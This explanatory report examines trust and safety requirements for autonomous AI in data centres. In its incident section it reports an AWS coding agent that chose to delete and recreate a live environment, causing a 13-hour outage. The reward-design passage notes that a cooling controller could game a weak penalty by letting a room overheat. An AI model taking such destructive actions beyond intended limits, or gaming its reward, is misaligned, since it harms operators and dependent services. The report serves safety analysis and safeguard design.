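# Trust and safety requirements for autonomous AI in data centres and other critical infrastructure

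## What data centres do and what can run them

A data centre is a building or set of rooms that houses computers and keeps them powered, cool and connected. Hospitals, banks, governments and websites run their software there, on machines they own or rent from a cloud provider. Operators have long automated some of the work of running a data centre, with tools ranging from thermostats to scripts that restart a crashed program, and AI can now do more of it. An autonomous system is AI that chooses and carries out an action without a person's approval. For example, it might lower the temperature of the cooling water or undo a faulty software update. Whether an operator should allow this depends on what the action can break, how quickly, and who could be harmed.

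### Inside the building

Most of the floor holds racks, tall metal cabinets full of servers, the computers that do the processing. Storage devices keep the data, and network equipment links the machines to each other and to the outside world. In *Best Practices Guide for Energy-Efficient Data Center Design*, a guide for the US Department of Energy, Van Geet and Sickinger (2024) note that data centre rooms can use many times as much electricity as ordinary offices, and that designers rank reliability far above energy efficiency.

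Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, which the cooling plant has to carry outdoors. In a common arrangement, fans push cold air into the aisle in front of the racks, the servers draw it through, and hot air leaves at the back. The hot air then passes over coils of chilled water. A chiller, a large refrigeration machine, cools that water again and passes the heat to a condenser or a cooling tower, where evaporating water removes it. Smaller sites often use air conditioners with rooftop condensers instead of chilled water. In cool weather, outside air can provide some of the cooling. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Cooling Water Efficiency Opportunities for Federal Data Centers*, walls or plastic curtains between the hot and cold aisles let operators use warmer chilled water and less airflow, which can cut the chiller's energy use by 20%.

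Savings like that are the main attraction of smarter control. The usual measure of efficiency is power usage effectiveness, the facility's total power divided by the power its computing equipment uses. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found an average of 1.52 across 644 respondents, so each watt of computing requires about another half watt, much of it for cooling. The Uptime Institute certifies data centres and has surveyed their operators for 16 years. Racks are also getting denser. About a quarter of respondents now have some that draw 30 kilowatts or more, and a denser room heats up faster when cooling stops.

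Power normally comes from the grid. If the grid fails, batteries in an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) carry the load while diesel generators start, and transfer switches move the building from one source to the other. Operators install spares at each stage. "N+1" means one unit more than the load needs, and "2N" means a complete second set. In the Uptime survey, 44% of operators mostly use 2N for power equipment and 40% use N+1.

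The plant's building control system uses sensors to measure temperatures, pressures and flows, controllers to adjust valves, pumps and fans, and screens to show staff the result. Separate software runs on the servers. Engineers now tend to build a large online service from many small programs that call one another, and they use a platform such as Kubernetes to start, stop and move those programs. Kubernetes continually compares what is running with what its operators have asked for and corrects any difference.

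### Facility decisions and service decisions

A facility decision changes the physical plant. It may alter a setpoint (the target value equipment must hold, such as a water temperature) or the sequencing (which chillers or pumps run, and in what order). A service decision changes the software, for example by restarting a program, editing a configuration, rolling back to an earlier version or deleting data.

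When a facility decision goes wrong, a room takes minutes or hours to overheat, sensors can track the rise in temperature, and the damage usually stays in one building. But operators cannot undo physical damage such as a burnt-out disk.

Within seconds, a bad configuration change can reach every machine that reads it, wherever those machines are, and the symptoms may appear far from the cause. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in service operations, gives the example of a new release of a payment program that never clears its memory. The program slows down, the checkout program retries its calls, and the extra traffic slows everything further. Restarting the payment program helps for a while but leaves the fault in place. Rolling back the release removes the fault, but the service recovers only once the queues behind it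 have cleared. The great advantage of service work is that operators can usually roll back a change, but they cannot undo a deletion without a good back-up.

The Microsoft outage of November 2026 disrupted health services in Britain, Canada and Australia at the same time, which no heatwave could have done. Hundreds of hospitals and doctors' surgeries in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) could not confirm appointments or open patient information, according to The National's *How are hospitals preparing for increased cyber attacks and power cuts?* (2026). A Toronto hospital network declared an emergency after losing email, and clinics in Australia had clerical problems. Microsoft blamed an internal technical and network-capacity problem.

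### Fixed rules, learned controllers and language-model agents

Fixed rules control most plant equipment today. An engineer specifies a condition and a response, such as opening a valve further if the water is warmer than 18°C, or stopping a compressor if the pressure passes a limit. Anyone can read and test such a rule, but it covers only the situations its author thought of and doesn't account for what else is happening in the building.

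A learned controller is a model trained on plant data or in simulation that sets numerical values such as temperatures and fan speeds. It takes in readings such as server load, room temperature and the weather, and it outputs the settings that its training favours. Designers often steer that training with a reward, a score that the controller learns to maximise. A simple one for cooling would be

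reward = −(energy used) − λ × (degrees above the temperature limit)

where λ is a weight the designer picks. If λ is too small, the controller can raise its score by letting the room overheat. Even with a sensible λ, the penalty teaches only when it applies. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review that also proposes a design of its own, cites evidence that controllers trained this way learn to respect a limit only after breaking it, and for that reason makes a separate safety component mandatory. None of the methods it compares combines safety guarantees, evidence from outside a simulator and the three other properties it looks for, among them control over a broad range of resources.

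A language-model agent is a language model that pursues an operational goal by reading data and calling software tools. The goal might be "find out why payments are slow and fix it". The agent looks at an alert, asks for a log, forms a guess, asks for something else that would test the guess, and eventually acts, stops or calls a person. Zhao and colleagues write each step as a choice

d ~ π(B, O, G, K, T, P)

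The next decision is d, π is the agent's way of choosing it, and "~" means the choice may involve chance. B stands for the causes the agent is still considering, O for everything observed so far, G for the map of which programs depend on which, and K for background knowledge such as manuals and past incidents. T is the list of tools and P the set of permissions. If d is an action, it must belong to the set of actions that need no new human decision. More evidence cannot enlarge that set, even if it makes the agent surer of its diagnosis. The formula describes how an agent ought to behave, but a language model will not follow it unaided, so something outside the model has to enforce the limit.

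That set of permitted actions is the agent's authority, which is distinct from its ability. Zhao and colleagues distinguish five levels of authority. At the lowest, a system only scores or ranks data that people supply. A copilot recommends actions, and a read-only investigator chooses its own queries but changes nothing. A supervised operator carries out actions that a person has approved one by one. At the highest level, the system carries out reversible actions of a kind that people have approved in advance. This report calls only that level autonomous. A simple rule that restarts a crashed program ranks near the top of this scale, above a very capable model that only makes recommendations. Of the 22 language-model systems that Zhao and colleagues audited, 14 were copilots, six were read-only investigators and only two could make changes.

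A single site can use all three kinds of decision-maker. An agent might investigate a hot rack, a learned controller might set the water temperature, and a fixed pressure limit might override both and shut down the chiller.

### The London heat failure of 2022

On 19 July 2022 London reached 40.3°C, and both data centres serving Guy's and St Thomas' hospitals failed that afternoon. The two sites were less than two miles apart, and each was the other's back-up. AI was not involved, but the case is useful because the NHS trust that runs the hospitals published a frank review with a detailed timeline (Guy's and St Thomas', 2023).

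At Guy's, the first high-temperature alert came at 11:29, at 26°C. The condensers on a nearby roof shed heat poorly in such hot air, so the pressure inside them rose, and at 12:18 a high-pressure trip switch shut down one cooling unit. Another 17 trips followed within 40 minutes. By 14:16 the room, which normally ran at about 20°C, had reached 50.3°C. Each switch followed a fixed rule as its designers intended, stopping a unit when its pressure got too high, but together the switches removed the cooling from a room full of running computers.

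St Thomas' kept most of its cooling and peaked at 36.2°C, within the operating range of its equipment, but its storage system began to fail at 14:22. The review gives some mixture of old components, heat and very dry air as the suspected cause, though how much each contributed is unknown. Staff had planned to move services from Guy's to St Thomas' that afternoon, but the failure left nowhere to move them.

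Both rooms were back to normal temperatures by 17:20, but restoring the software took weeks. Engineers had to rebuild old, interconnected systems that few people understood, and some of the instructions were on a damaged server.

The outage affected 371 systems, and doctors worked on paper without their patients' records. By the end of September, staff had reported 166 related incidents. The Trust classed 145 of them as causing no harm and 20 as causing low harm, such as an omitted medicine or a late follow-up to a scan. In the one case classed as moderate, surgeons cancelled a pancreas transplant because they could not get blood results quickly enough to monitor the patient afterwards. The donated pancreas went unused, though the patient later had a successful transplant. Guy's and St Thomas' has since stated that no patient came to serious harm. Incident reporting fell during the outage,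 so the count of minor harms may be too low, but reviewers also examined deaths, complaints and a sample of critical care admissions.

Unplanned technology costs came to £1.4 million. When the heatwave hit, a £195,000 request to replace the cooling units at Guy's was still awaiting approval.

A similar failure happened in June 2026, when the chillers of the data centre at Queen Alexandra Hospital in Portsmouth stopped working in record heat and the hospital postponed some appointments and procedures, as the Russian trade site ServerNews reported in *Британская больница Queen Alexandra объявила о критическом инциденте* (2026).

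Outages can also harm people outside hospitals. During the Microsoft outage, 15 guests at a German hotel suffered chlorine poisoning because the sauna area's warning system relied on email to alert staff, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft 365 outage leads to chlorine gas poisoning of 15 hotel guests*, which relayed another outlet's report. The engineers running the email service had no way of knowing that a chlorine alarm depended on it. An operator who judges a service action only by its likely cost to the business can miss such risks.

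### How often data centres fail, and what it costs

In Uptime's 2026 survey, 47% of 715 operators reported an outage with some impact in the past three years, down from 74% of 494 in 2020. A tenth of those with an outage, or about one in twenty of all operators surveyed, rated their worst one serious or severe. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) defines the severity scale, whose top two grades include possible safety effects as well as financial loss.

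The cost figures are based on far fewer answers. Of 77 respondents who had suffered a significant, serious or severe outage, 29% put the cost of the most damaging one below $100,000, 52% put it between $100,000 and $1 million, and 19% put it above $1 million.

Power was the main cause of outages for 56% of 85 respondents, up from 45% of 96 the year before. With samples this small, chance alone could account for the rise, and Donnellan and colleagues suspect that the 2025 figure of 45% was unusually low. Power's lead is solid, since it has ranked above every other cause each year since 2020. Uptime does not count a grid failure as a cause, because it expects a data centre to keep running through one, so it attributes the outage to the building's own equipment. In a separate Uptime survey, 129 respondents who had suffered major power-related outages could each name up to three common causes.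 The UPS was named by 39%, the transfer switch from the utility supply by 34% and the generators by 28%.

Of the operators with a recent outage, 89% thought that better management, processes or configuration would have prevented it. People tend to overestimate in hindsight how preventable an outage was, but the figure helps to explain the appeal of a machine that follows the procedure every time. It also points to a danger, because an autonomous service system would be changing configurations, among other things.

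### Hazards and the responses to them

A hazard is a state of the plant or service that can lead to harm. A server room at 45°C is a hazard because it can lead to harms such as ruined disks and a cancelled transplant. The distinction matters when specifying an autonomous system because the designer can measure and act on a hazard before anyone suffers.

Avoiding a hazard means making it impossible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of restricting an AI system's ability to edit a computer's files. An agent without that ability cannot delete the files by mistake, even if it reasons badly.

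Mitigation makes harm less likely or less severe while the hazard remains. In London, staff sprayed the condensers with cold water, which helped the cooling units cope with the heatwave. Mitigation has to happen in time, and here it was late because a hose connector broke at St Thomas' and nobody at Guy's had checked beforehand where the water supply was.

Containment means stopping harm from spreading once it has begun. Each storage array at St Thomas' could lose two disks without losing data. But when further disks failed during the repair, the engineers had to send parts of the system to a specialist recovery company.

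## Why handing over control depends on trust

If an autonomous system shuts down the wrong chiller and causes an outage, the operator has to answer to customers. The operator can avoid that risk by switching the system off or never enabling it. Many therefore argue that trust is a precondition for autonomy, because even a highly capable system will control nothing until the people responsible for the building are willing to rely on it.

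### The case for putting trust first

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research from several fields, treats trust as an attitude. People who trust a machine or another person expect help in reaching a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose by depending on that help. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow, such as leaving a controller in charge overnight.

Trust seems to matter more when people are answerable for the result. In an experiment that Lee and See describe, people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump, in one condition to an automatic controller and in another to what they believed was a human colleague. The same controller ran the pump both times. Trust was more strongly linked to the decision to hand over when people knew they were dealing with a machine. The experimenters attributed this to people sharing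 responsibility with a colleague but keeping all of it when they delegate to a machine.

Operators can refuse to use automation they distrust. When paper mills introduced automated controllers, some operators rejected them, and the mills lost part of the benefit. Such distrust can sustain itself, because people who don't use a system learn little about what it can do. The problem is worst for systems that take actions. An engineer can check an AI's reading of an alarm against the raw data and ignore its advice, but can't watch it control a pump without letting it do so.

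Low trust can lead operators to monitor a system unnecessarily, which adds to their workload, according to research cited in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025). Approving every action also adds work, which grows with the number of actions. Roy Illsley, an analyst quoted in TechTarget's *AgenticOps for infrastructure faces a deterministic dilemma* (2026), expects companies to eventually want people out of the loop because they slow everything down. Jonathan Lebert of the consultancy Booz Allen sees less urgency, telling TechTarget that organisations get the most from AI today when it supports human decisions. If he is right, operators can withhold control and still get much of the value.

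### Trust and actual use

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the studies that measured both people's trust in automation and their use of it. The correlation across people was, on average, quite low, though it should be higher if trust governs reliance. In the experiments they reviewed that varied the automation's reliability, better reliability raised people's trust ratings twice as fast as it raised their use of the system.

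Ranes and colleagues found a similar gap among 17 US military aviators. The aviators completed four trials of a computer task that simulates the competing demands of a cockpit, and they could switch on automation for each of its four subtasks. The automation was 70% reliable in some trials and 90% in others. Neither the aviators' general inclination to trust technology nor their stated trust in this system predicted how much they used it. Instead, they were more likely to hand over subtasks that changed constantly, and they accepted more of the system's prompts to use automation when their workload was high. Using the automation improved their scores but didn't make the work feel lighter. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of trust, and the simulated task didn't carry the risks of real flight.

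The absence of danger in these studies may matter. *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, which describes an experiment with 88 people, proposes that trust affects dependence only if the operator has a real choice and takes a risk by depending on the system. A manager deciding whether to let AI run a live cooling plant meets both conditions. A night-shift technician may have little choice, and may use the system because the manager installed it or because there are too many alarms to handle alone. None of these studies examined data centres, but they suggest a narrower version of the argument, that trust matters most when someone decides how much authority to grant and less in the daily use that follows.

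The person granting authority doesn't have to trust the AI model itself. Lee and See point out that people trust engineers they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the profession. Lebert similarly argues that trust in AI agents will come from monitoring, continuous evaluation and other safeguards, since no model will be perfect. For example, an operator might sensibly let an unproven controller vary the water temperature by one degree if a separate device will take over when the room gets too warm.

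### Whether reliability should come first

An engineer could object that feelings are irrelevant because a controller either keeps the room cool or doesn't. On this view, operators should demand proof of reliability and base their trust on it.

Making a tool reliable should come before persuading staff to trust it, because trust is too easy to produce by other means. Lee and See report that a formal photograph of the author made a research article seem more trustworthy, and that cool colours and a balanced layout did the same for an online interface. Weinschenk (2024), in *Building trust*, an article for the Uptime Institute, recommends that respected team leaders demonstrate new AI tools to their colleagues. That would probably reassure staff whether or not the tool was good. Weinschenk also suggests displaying an estimate of how accurate the tool's predictions are, which gives staff something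 they can check.

The objection fails, though, as a description of how people behave. Trust falls as reliability falls, but researchers have put the sharp drop at 90%, 70% and 60% reliability, depending on the system. A small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant error, because people can learn to work around a constant error. Early failures had a lasting effect on trust, even after the automation improved. In one experiment, people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that performed exactly as well. Experienced plant engineers may be especially hard to win over, since drivers using a faulty navigation aid lost more trust in it in a city they knew well.

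Trust also takes time to catch up. Lee and See report that a first-order differential equation can describe its rise and fall. The simplest equation of that type is

dT/dt = (C − T) / τ

where T is the operator's trust, C is the system's capability as the operator experiences it, on the same scale, and τ (tau) is a time constant. After a fault has damaged trust and engineers have repaired it, trust recovers 63% of the lost ground in a time τ and 95% in 3τ. In one study, a time-series model of this general kind accounted for 60% to 86% of the variation in operators' reliance. This is compatible with the low correlation that Patton and Wickens found, because they compared different people and the model follows changes over time.

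But the equation assumes that operators can see C. In experiments, trust did not fully recover after the automation improved, and Lee and See suggest this was because operators who had gone back to manual control could no longer see how well it worked. Shadow mode is a partial remedy. The system runs on live data, and its decisions are recorded but not carried out, so staff can compare them with their own. However, this can't show how the plant would have responded.

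Nobody can measure a system's reliability under all conditions. A cooling controller's good performance over a thousand mild days is little evidence of how it would perform on a day as hot as the one in July 2022 when both of the London hospitals' data centres failed. Someone has to judge whether the evidence covers the conditions ahead, and competent engineers can disagree about the same record. Evidence of reliability reduces how much operators have to take on trust, but won't eliminate it in a plant exposed to rare events.

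### Misuse, disuse and calibrated trust

Another objection to the precondition argument is that it implies more trust is better. Four terms that Parasuraman and Riley defined in 1997 help show why this is wrong. Use means that operators voluntarily switch automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, and disuse is neglecting it or using it too little. Abuse means that designers and managers automate a task without regard for how this will affect the people who have to work with the automation, and it can lead to both misuse and disuse.

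Lee and See give two examples of misuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for at least a day before it ran aground. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over as it flew the plane into a crash. Misuse, like disuse, can reinforce itself. People watch a trusted system less, so they may miss its occasional faults and go on trusting it. Long reliance can also weaken their habit of checking and their manual skills.

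Parasuraman and Riley found that false alarms are a common cause of disuse of automation, and that they often arise because designers ignore how rare the fault is. Suppose an AI system checks cooling pumps, detects 99% of failing ones and wrongly flags 1% of healthy ones. If one pump in 1,000 is failing, 100,000 checks will cover 100 failing pumps and 99,900 healthy ones. The system will flag 99 of the failing pumps and 999 of the healthy ones. Only about one alarm in 11 is real, so staff who have walked to ten healthy pumps may not hurry to the next. That would be a reasonable response, even though the system is 99% accurate.

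Whether too much trust or too little is worse depends on the task. Operators who don't use an energy-saving controller waste some electricity, but relying on it in conditions it can't handle could overheat the room. With a fire alarm, too little trust is worse, because ignoring a good alarm could be fatal, while responding to a poor one wastes time. An operator who tries only to increase trust will eventually misuse a system by relying on it too much.

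The aim is calibrated trust, meaning reliance on a system that matches how reliable it is for the task in hand. Lee and See, who apply the idea to the attitude as well as the behaviour, add two refinements:

- Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. A manager who feels equally comfortable with a controller that is right 90% of the time and one that is right 99.9% of the time has poor resolution. Over 10,000 decisions, the first makes 1,000 mistakes and the second makes ten.
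- Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function, or to a particular moment. Staff might rightly trust an AI system to rank alarms and distrust it to change a pump's settings, or trust it in spring and watch it closely in a heatwave.

They advise designers to "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." In practice, this includes showing how the system has performed in different situations and training staff to recognise the conditions in which it performs badly.

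### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See describe three kinds of information on which people base their trust in automation. Performance is what the automation does, including its record so far. For a cooling controller, this might be how often the room went over its temperature limit last summer. Process is how the automation works, and whether its method suits the situation. An engineer might want to know whether the controller uses the weather forecast, or whether it ignores a stuck sensor. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether the operator is using it for that. A controller designed to save energy in offices could have a good record and sound methods and still be wrong for a server room.

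Trust that rests on only one of these is fragile. If operators trust a system only because of its good record, one strange failure can destroy their confidence, because they have nothing else to explain it or to suggest that it was a one-off. People also acquire the information in different orders. Operators who had read a description of a system's purpose had high trust in it before they had seen it do anything. Vendors' brochures presumably have the same effect.

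A fixed rule is easy to judge on performance, process and purpose. A learned controller can build up a track record, but its process is much harder to inspect. With a language-model agent, purpose is also less informative, because the underlying model may have been built for general use rather than for running a data centre. Lee and See raise the possibility that a simpler, less capable system will sometimes give better results than a more capable one that its operators can't understand, because people will rely on the simpler one at the right times. They leave open how often simplicity is worth the loss of capability.

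The way a system presents information also affects trust. Weinschenk describes an Australian experiment in which people used AI suggestions to manage a burst water pipe. They trusted the suggestions more when they had less to keep in mind. When the system displayed the odds attached to each decision, trust did not fall as the mental load rose. The load would be high in a real incident, so an operator should test such a display under similar load and check that it also lowers trust when the odds are poor.

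### What data centre operators would allow

The best recent evidence on attitudes comes from Uptime's 2026 survey. Donnellan and colleagues asked operators which of several tasks they would let AI make operational decisions about, assuming it had been adequately trained on historical data. There were 630 answers in 2025 and 613 in 2026.

| Task | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing sensor data and alarms | 73% | 71% |
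| Predictive maintenance (forecasting which equipment needs attention) | 70% | 65% |
| Writing documents such as operating procedures | 55% | 55% |
| Controlling equipment, for example its setpoints | 35% | 31% |
| Staffing and shift arrangements | 21% | 24% |
| Changing configurations | 14% | 16% |
| None of these | 6% | 9% |

Acceptance is high when a person can review the AI's output before it affects the plant. It falls by more than half between predictive maintenance and setpoint changes, even though the question about setpoints covered only changes within predefined ranges. The 16% figure for configuration refers to mechanical and electrical equipment, so it is weak evidence of whether operators would let an agent reconfigure software.

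The levels of trust are more informative than the changes since 2025. With about 600 answers a year, chance could move a percentage near 50% by around five points, and none of these figures moved by more than that. *Most corporate IT is off premises. Data center costs, staffing remain difficult* (Dubie, 2026) quotes Uptime analyst Jacquie Davis, who took the drop in trust as a sign that many operators are far from handing over control tasks. Her conclusion is sound, but the low levels support it better than the drop does, and the figure for configuration changes rose slightly.

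On another question in the same survey, the share of operators who see a lower risk of human error as a benefit of AI fell from 51% to 40%, a change too large to put down to chance. The share expecting greater efficiency also fell, from 58% to 52%. Donnellan and colleagues suggest that operators are reacting to repeated reports of AI errors in other businesses. Poor data from the plant is a less likely reason, since on average more than 90% of respondents were mostly or very confident in the data from their sensors, software and equipment.

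The survey's main weakness is that it did not specify a type of AI. One respondent may have pictured a learned controller that adjusts fans, and another a chatbot with access to the switchgear. Donnellan and colleagues think that many operators form their views from reports about consumer chatbots, because few have used AI designed for data centres and those who have tend not to share their results. Many answers may therefore reflect the reputation of consumer chatbots rather than that of data-centre AI.

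Wording also makes a large difference. Weinschenk reports that 42% of operators in Uptime's 2024 survey would not trust AI with operational decisions even if it had been properly trained, up 18 points in two years. A year later, only 6% rejected every task on the list. Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in a year. More plausibly, people refuse to trust AI with "operational decisions" in general but accept it for particular ones, such as sorting alarms. An operator who wants to know what staff will accept should ask about specific tasks and a specific system.

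The figures also don't show whether operators are too cautious. Keeping AI away from setpoints is disuse only if the system on offer is reliable; otherwise it is good judgement. TechTarget cites an April 2026 Microsoft Research report in which agents built on leading language models corrupted documents 25% of the time, on average, over 20-step tasks. Newer models may do better, and editing documents differs from running a chiller, but a manager who read that report had a reason to hesitate.

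### Why network staff report more autonomy

In May 2026, Bob Laliberte of the analyst firm theCUBE Research asked 330 IT professionals how they used AI in networking decisions. According to TechTarget, 28.5% said AI acted autonomously, and 60% had AI recommend changes that a person then triggered. Another 10% used it only for recommendations, and 1.2% only for alerts. In Laliberte's earlier surveys, the share reporting autonomous actions was usually about 20%.

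Laliberte asked network staff what they do, while Donnellan and colleagues asked data centre operators what they would permit, so comparing 28.5% with Uptime's 16% or 31% doesn't show which group is more willing to hand over control. In Laliberte's survey, someone who lets AI reroute traffic around a failed link counts as a user of autonomous actions, even if they would never let it control anything else.

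Network staff and plant operators also do different work. Network staff handle so many small faults that approving each fix is a burden, and they can usually reverse a bad change. Plant operators have more reason for caution because they can't undo physical damage. The two groups overlap, though, because Uptime's respondents include both IT managers and people who look after the building.

Senior executives may be more optimistic than either group. *The end of the human in the loop*, an article about a survey by the network equipment company Extreme Networks, reports that 57% of 200 senior technology executives expected to remove people from the decision-making loop within a year. The company has a commercial interest in the subject, and executives' expectations are weaker evidence than systems already in use.

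Even among Laliberte's respondents, 59.7% gave "trust or time to validate and be comfortable with the technology" as the biggest barrier to autonomous actions. This answer combines two obstacles, so it is weaker support than it first appears for the idea that trust comes first. A good trial could satisfy a team that needs time to validate a system. If a team already has the evidence and still feels uneasy, it needs something else, perhaps a clearer account of how the system works or a limit on the damage it can do. Respondents could not choose between the two obstacles, so the survey can't show how many faced each one.

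## What past incidents show

Operators who want evidence before they hand over control can start by studying past automation failures. A good account of an incident identifies the missing safeguards, so other operators can check whether they have them. Many accounts trace the failure only to the person or program that gave the last command.

### How to analyse an incident

The following procedure works whether that command came from a person, a script or an AI model.

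1. Rebuild the timeline. Record what happened and when, from logs if they exist, and leave out judgements. "The agent deleted the database at 14:02" belongs in the timeline, but "the agent carelessly deleted the database" does not.
2. Draw who or what could act, and what each could see. Include staff, programs, permission systems and suppliers. Note what information each had at the time, which is usually less than investigators have later.
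3. List the safeguards that were missing or failed. A safeguard counts as missing if it existed but did not cover the route that the command took.
4. Ask which safeguard would have changed the outcome. Put each one into the timeline in turn and replay events from there. If the ending stays the same, the safeguard may still be worth having, but this incident is no argument for it.

In a replay of the London heat failure of 2022, a better temperature alarm at Guy's Hospital would have changed little, because staff received an alert 49 minutes before the first cooling unit stopped. A tested water supply for spraying the condensers might have kept some units running, because staff could have used it during those 49 minutes.

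*Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) sets out a formal method called Causal Analysis based on System Theory, or CAST. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a problem of control. People, software and organisations share the job of keeping a system within its limits, such as a maximum room temperature. An accident means that their control was inadequate, even if no part broke.

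An investigator using CAST starts by recording the loss, the hazard that led to it, the limit that the system broke and the sequence of events. The investigator then draws the control structure, a diagram of who gives commands to whom and what information comes back. For each person or component in the diagram, the investigator asks what it was responsible for, what it did that was unsafe, what picture of the situation it was working from, and why the action made sense at the time. The investigator then looks for problems that run through the whole structure, such as poor communication, tight budgets or gradual changes that nobody reassessed, and finally makes recommendations. Joel Parker Henderson, in *Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST)*, a summary of Leveson's handbook, adds that someone must be responsible for each recommendation and check later whether it worked. Leveson also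 has a method, STPA, for finding hazards before anything goes wrong.

Asking why an action made sense protects against hindsight bias, the tendency to believe after an event that people could have predicted it. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* gives the example of Comair Flight 5191, which crashed in Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006 after the crew took off from runway 26, which was too short for their aircraft, instead of runway 22. Nothing on the aircraft had failed. US investigators named the crew's failure to use the available cues as a probable cause. A CAST analysis by a Comair pilot asked why the crew believed they were on the right runway. Their chart did not match the taxi route, which had changed during construction work, and the airline had left a local notice out of their flight papers. The two runways looked very similar from where the aircraft stood,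 and a lone controller, short of sleep, cleared it for take-off without confirming its position. Blaming the crew would have left these problems in place for the next crew.

Walsh and Schulker (2025), in *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems*, applied the method to AI, sorting 100 cases from a public database of AI incidents into seven kinds of loss and 14 hazards. Death or injury and property damage were the most common losses. They concluded that the losses and hazards were not specific to AI, though the unsafe actions that led to them might be. An operator can therefore begin with the hazards already known at a site, such as an overheated room or a deleted database, and ask how an AI system might cause them in new ways.

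### The Cost Explorer interruption of December 2025

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had let its AI coding agent, Kiro, change a live system two months earlier. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was down for 13 hours, according to Reuters, which relayed the report. The system was Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending. It failed in one of two AWS regions (geographic groups of data centres) in mainland China, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system*.

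Employees said AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave the tools the same permissions, according to a forum copy of the newspaper's article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. Engineers would normally need a second person's approval before making such changes, but they did not in this case. One senior employee called this outage and another like it "small but entirely foreseeable".

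Amazon published a rebuttal the next day, blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI" and saying the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It called the interruption brief, without giving its length, and said no customers had enquired about it. Amazon had told the newspaper that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

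The two sides also disagree about the other outage, which employees linked to a different tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", but in the newspaper's article it said only that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. Both statements can be true if a tool disrupted something internal.

Three controls could have stopped the request from leading to the deletion: the engineer, Kiro's default request for authorisation, and the permissions attached to the engineer's role. Neither account states whether Kiro requested authorisation and the engineer gave it, or what information Kiro had about the environment it deleted. A full CAST analysis would need both facts.

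### Whether the AI or the permissions were at fault

The employees say the agent chose badly, while Amazon says an engineer working by hand could have made the same mistake. In either case, a role without permission to delete the environment would have prevented the deletion, and so would a colleague who read the plan and refused to approve it. An operator can therefore learn the main lesson without settling the dispute.

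But the dispute does matter for deciding how tight the permissions should be. The expected number of harmful changes is roughly

N = n × p × q

where n is the number of changes attempted, p is the chance that a change would do serious damage if carried out, and q is the chance that permissions and reviews let a damaging change through. Amazon's argument is about q. It is sound as far as it goes, since no tool can delete an environment without permission to do so.

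An agent can change n and p, however. If an engineer makes ten changes a day, one in 10,000 changes is damaging, and nothing blocks them (q = 1), the engineer will make one harmful change every 1,000 days on average. An equally careful agent making 200 changes a day would make one every 50 days. Safeguards would have to stop 19 out of 20 of the agent's damaging changes to bring it back to the engineer's rate. These numbers are invented, but they show why it is a mistake to give agents the same permissions as their users. Permissions that are tolerable for a person may be too loose for an agent that is just as careful but makes many more changes.

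Amazon's new safeguards include mandatory peer review for access to production (live) systems. The Stack's *AWS adds safeguards, denies AI agent caused outage* points out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access for agents. If a colleague approves an engineer's access in the morning, an agent using that access could still delete an environment in the afternoon, so reviewing the deletion itself would give better protection.

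A human reviewer may still make the same mistake as the machine. Walsh and Schulker describe a health system that used a model to select patients for extra care. The model used predicted insurance claims as a stand-in for medical need, and so gave low scores to Black patients, who were sicker than white patients with the same score. Patients above the 97th percentile got the extra care automatically, and doctors assessed the others above the 55th. The doctors' review should have caught many of the errors, but they trusted the model and showed a similar bias. A data centre reviewer who sees only the agent's own summary of a change would run a similar risk of repeating the agent's mistakes.

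### The AWS outage of October 2025

Conventional automation caused a much larger AWS failure on 19 and 20 October 2025. It began in AWS's Northern Virginia region with DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. The messaging app Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains the fault in detail.

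Programs find DynamoDB through the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns a name into the addresses of machines. AWS updates those addresses automatically. A program called the Planner periodically writes a new plan listing the machines that should receive traffic, and programs called Enactors put the plans into effect. AWS ran three independent Enactors in different places for resilience. The failure occurred when two of them, called A and B here, interacted at an unlucky moment. The plan numbers are made up.

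1. Enactor A picks up plan 100 and checks that it is newer than the plan in force. It is, so A starts work, but then meets unusual delays.
2. The Planner keeps producing newer plans. Enactor B picks up plan 140 and quickly applies it everywhere.
3. B starts a clean-up program, which deletes plans much older than 140.
4. Meanwhile A reaches DynamoDB's main address record and replaces plan 140 with plan 100. It doesn't repeat its check, which is now out of date.
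5. The clean-up program deletes plan 100, although it is now in force. DynamoDB's name no longer leads to any machine.

Losing the active plan also left the system in a state where no Enactor could apply another one, so engineers had to repair it by hand.

| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 23:48, 19 October | DynamoDB's addresses disappear and new connections fail |
| 00:38, 20 October | Engineers trace the outage to DNS |
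| 01:15 | Temporary fixes restore some internal tools needed for the repair |
| 02:25 | Engineers restore the DNS records, and customers can reconnect over the next 15 minutes |
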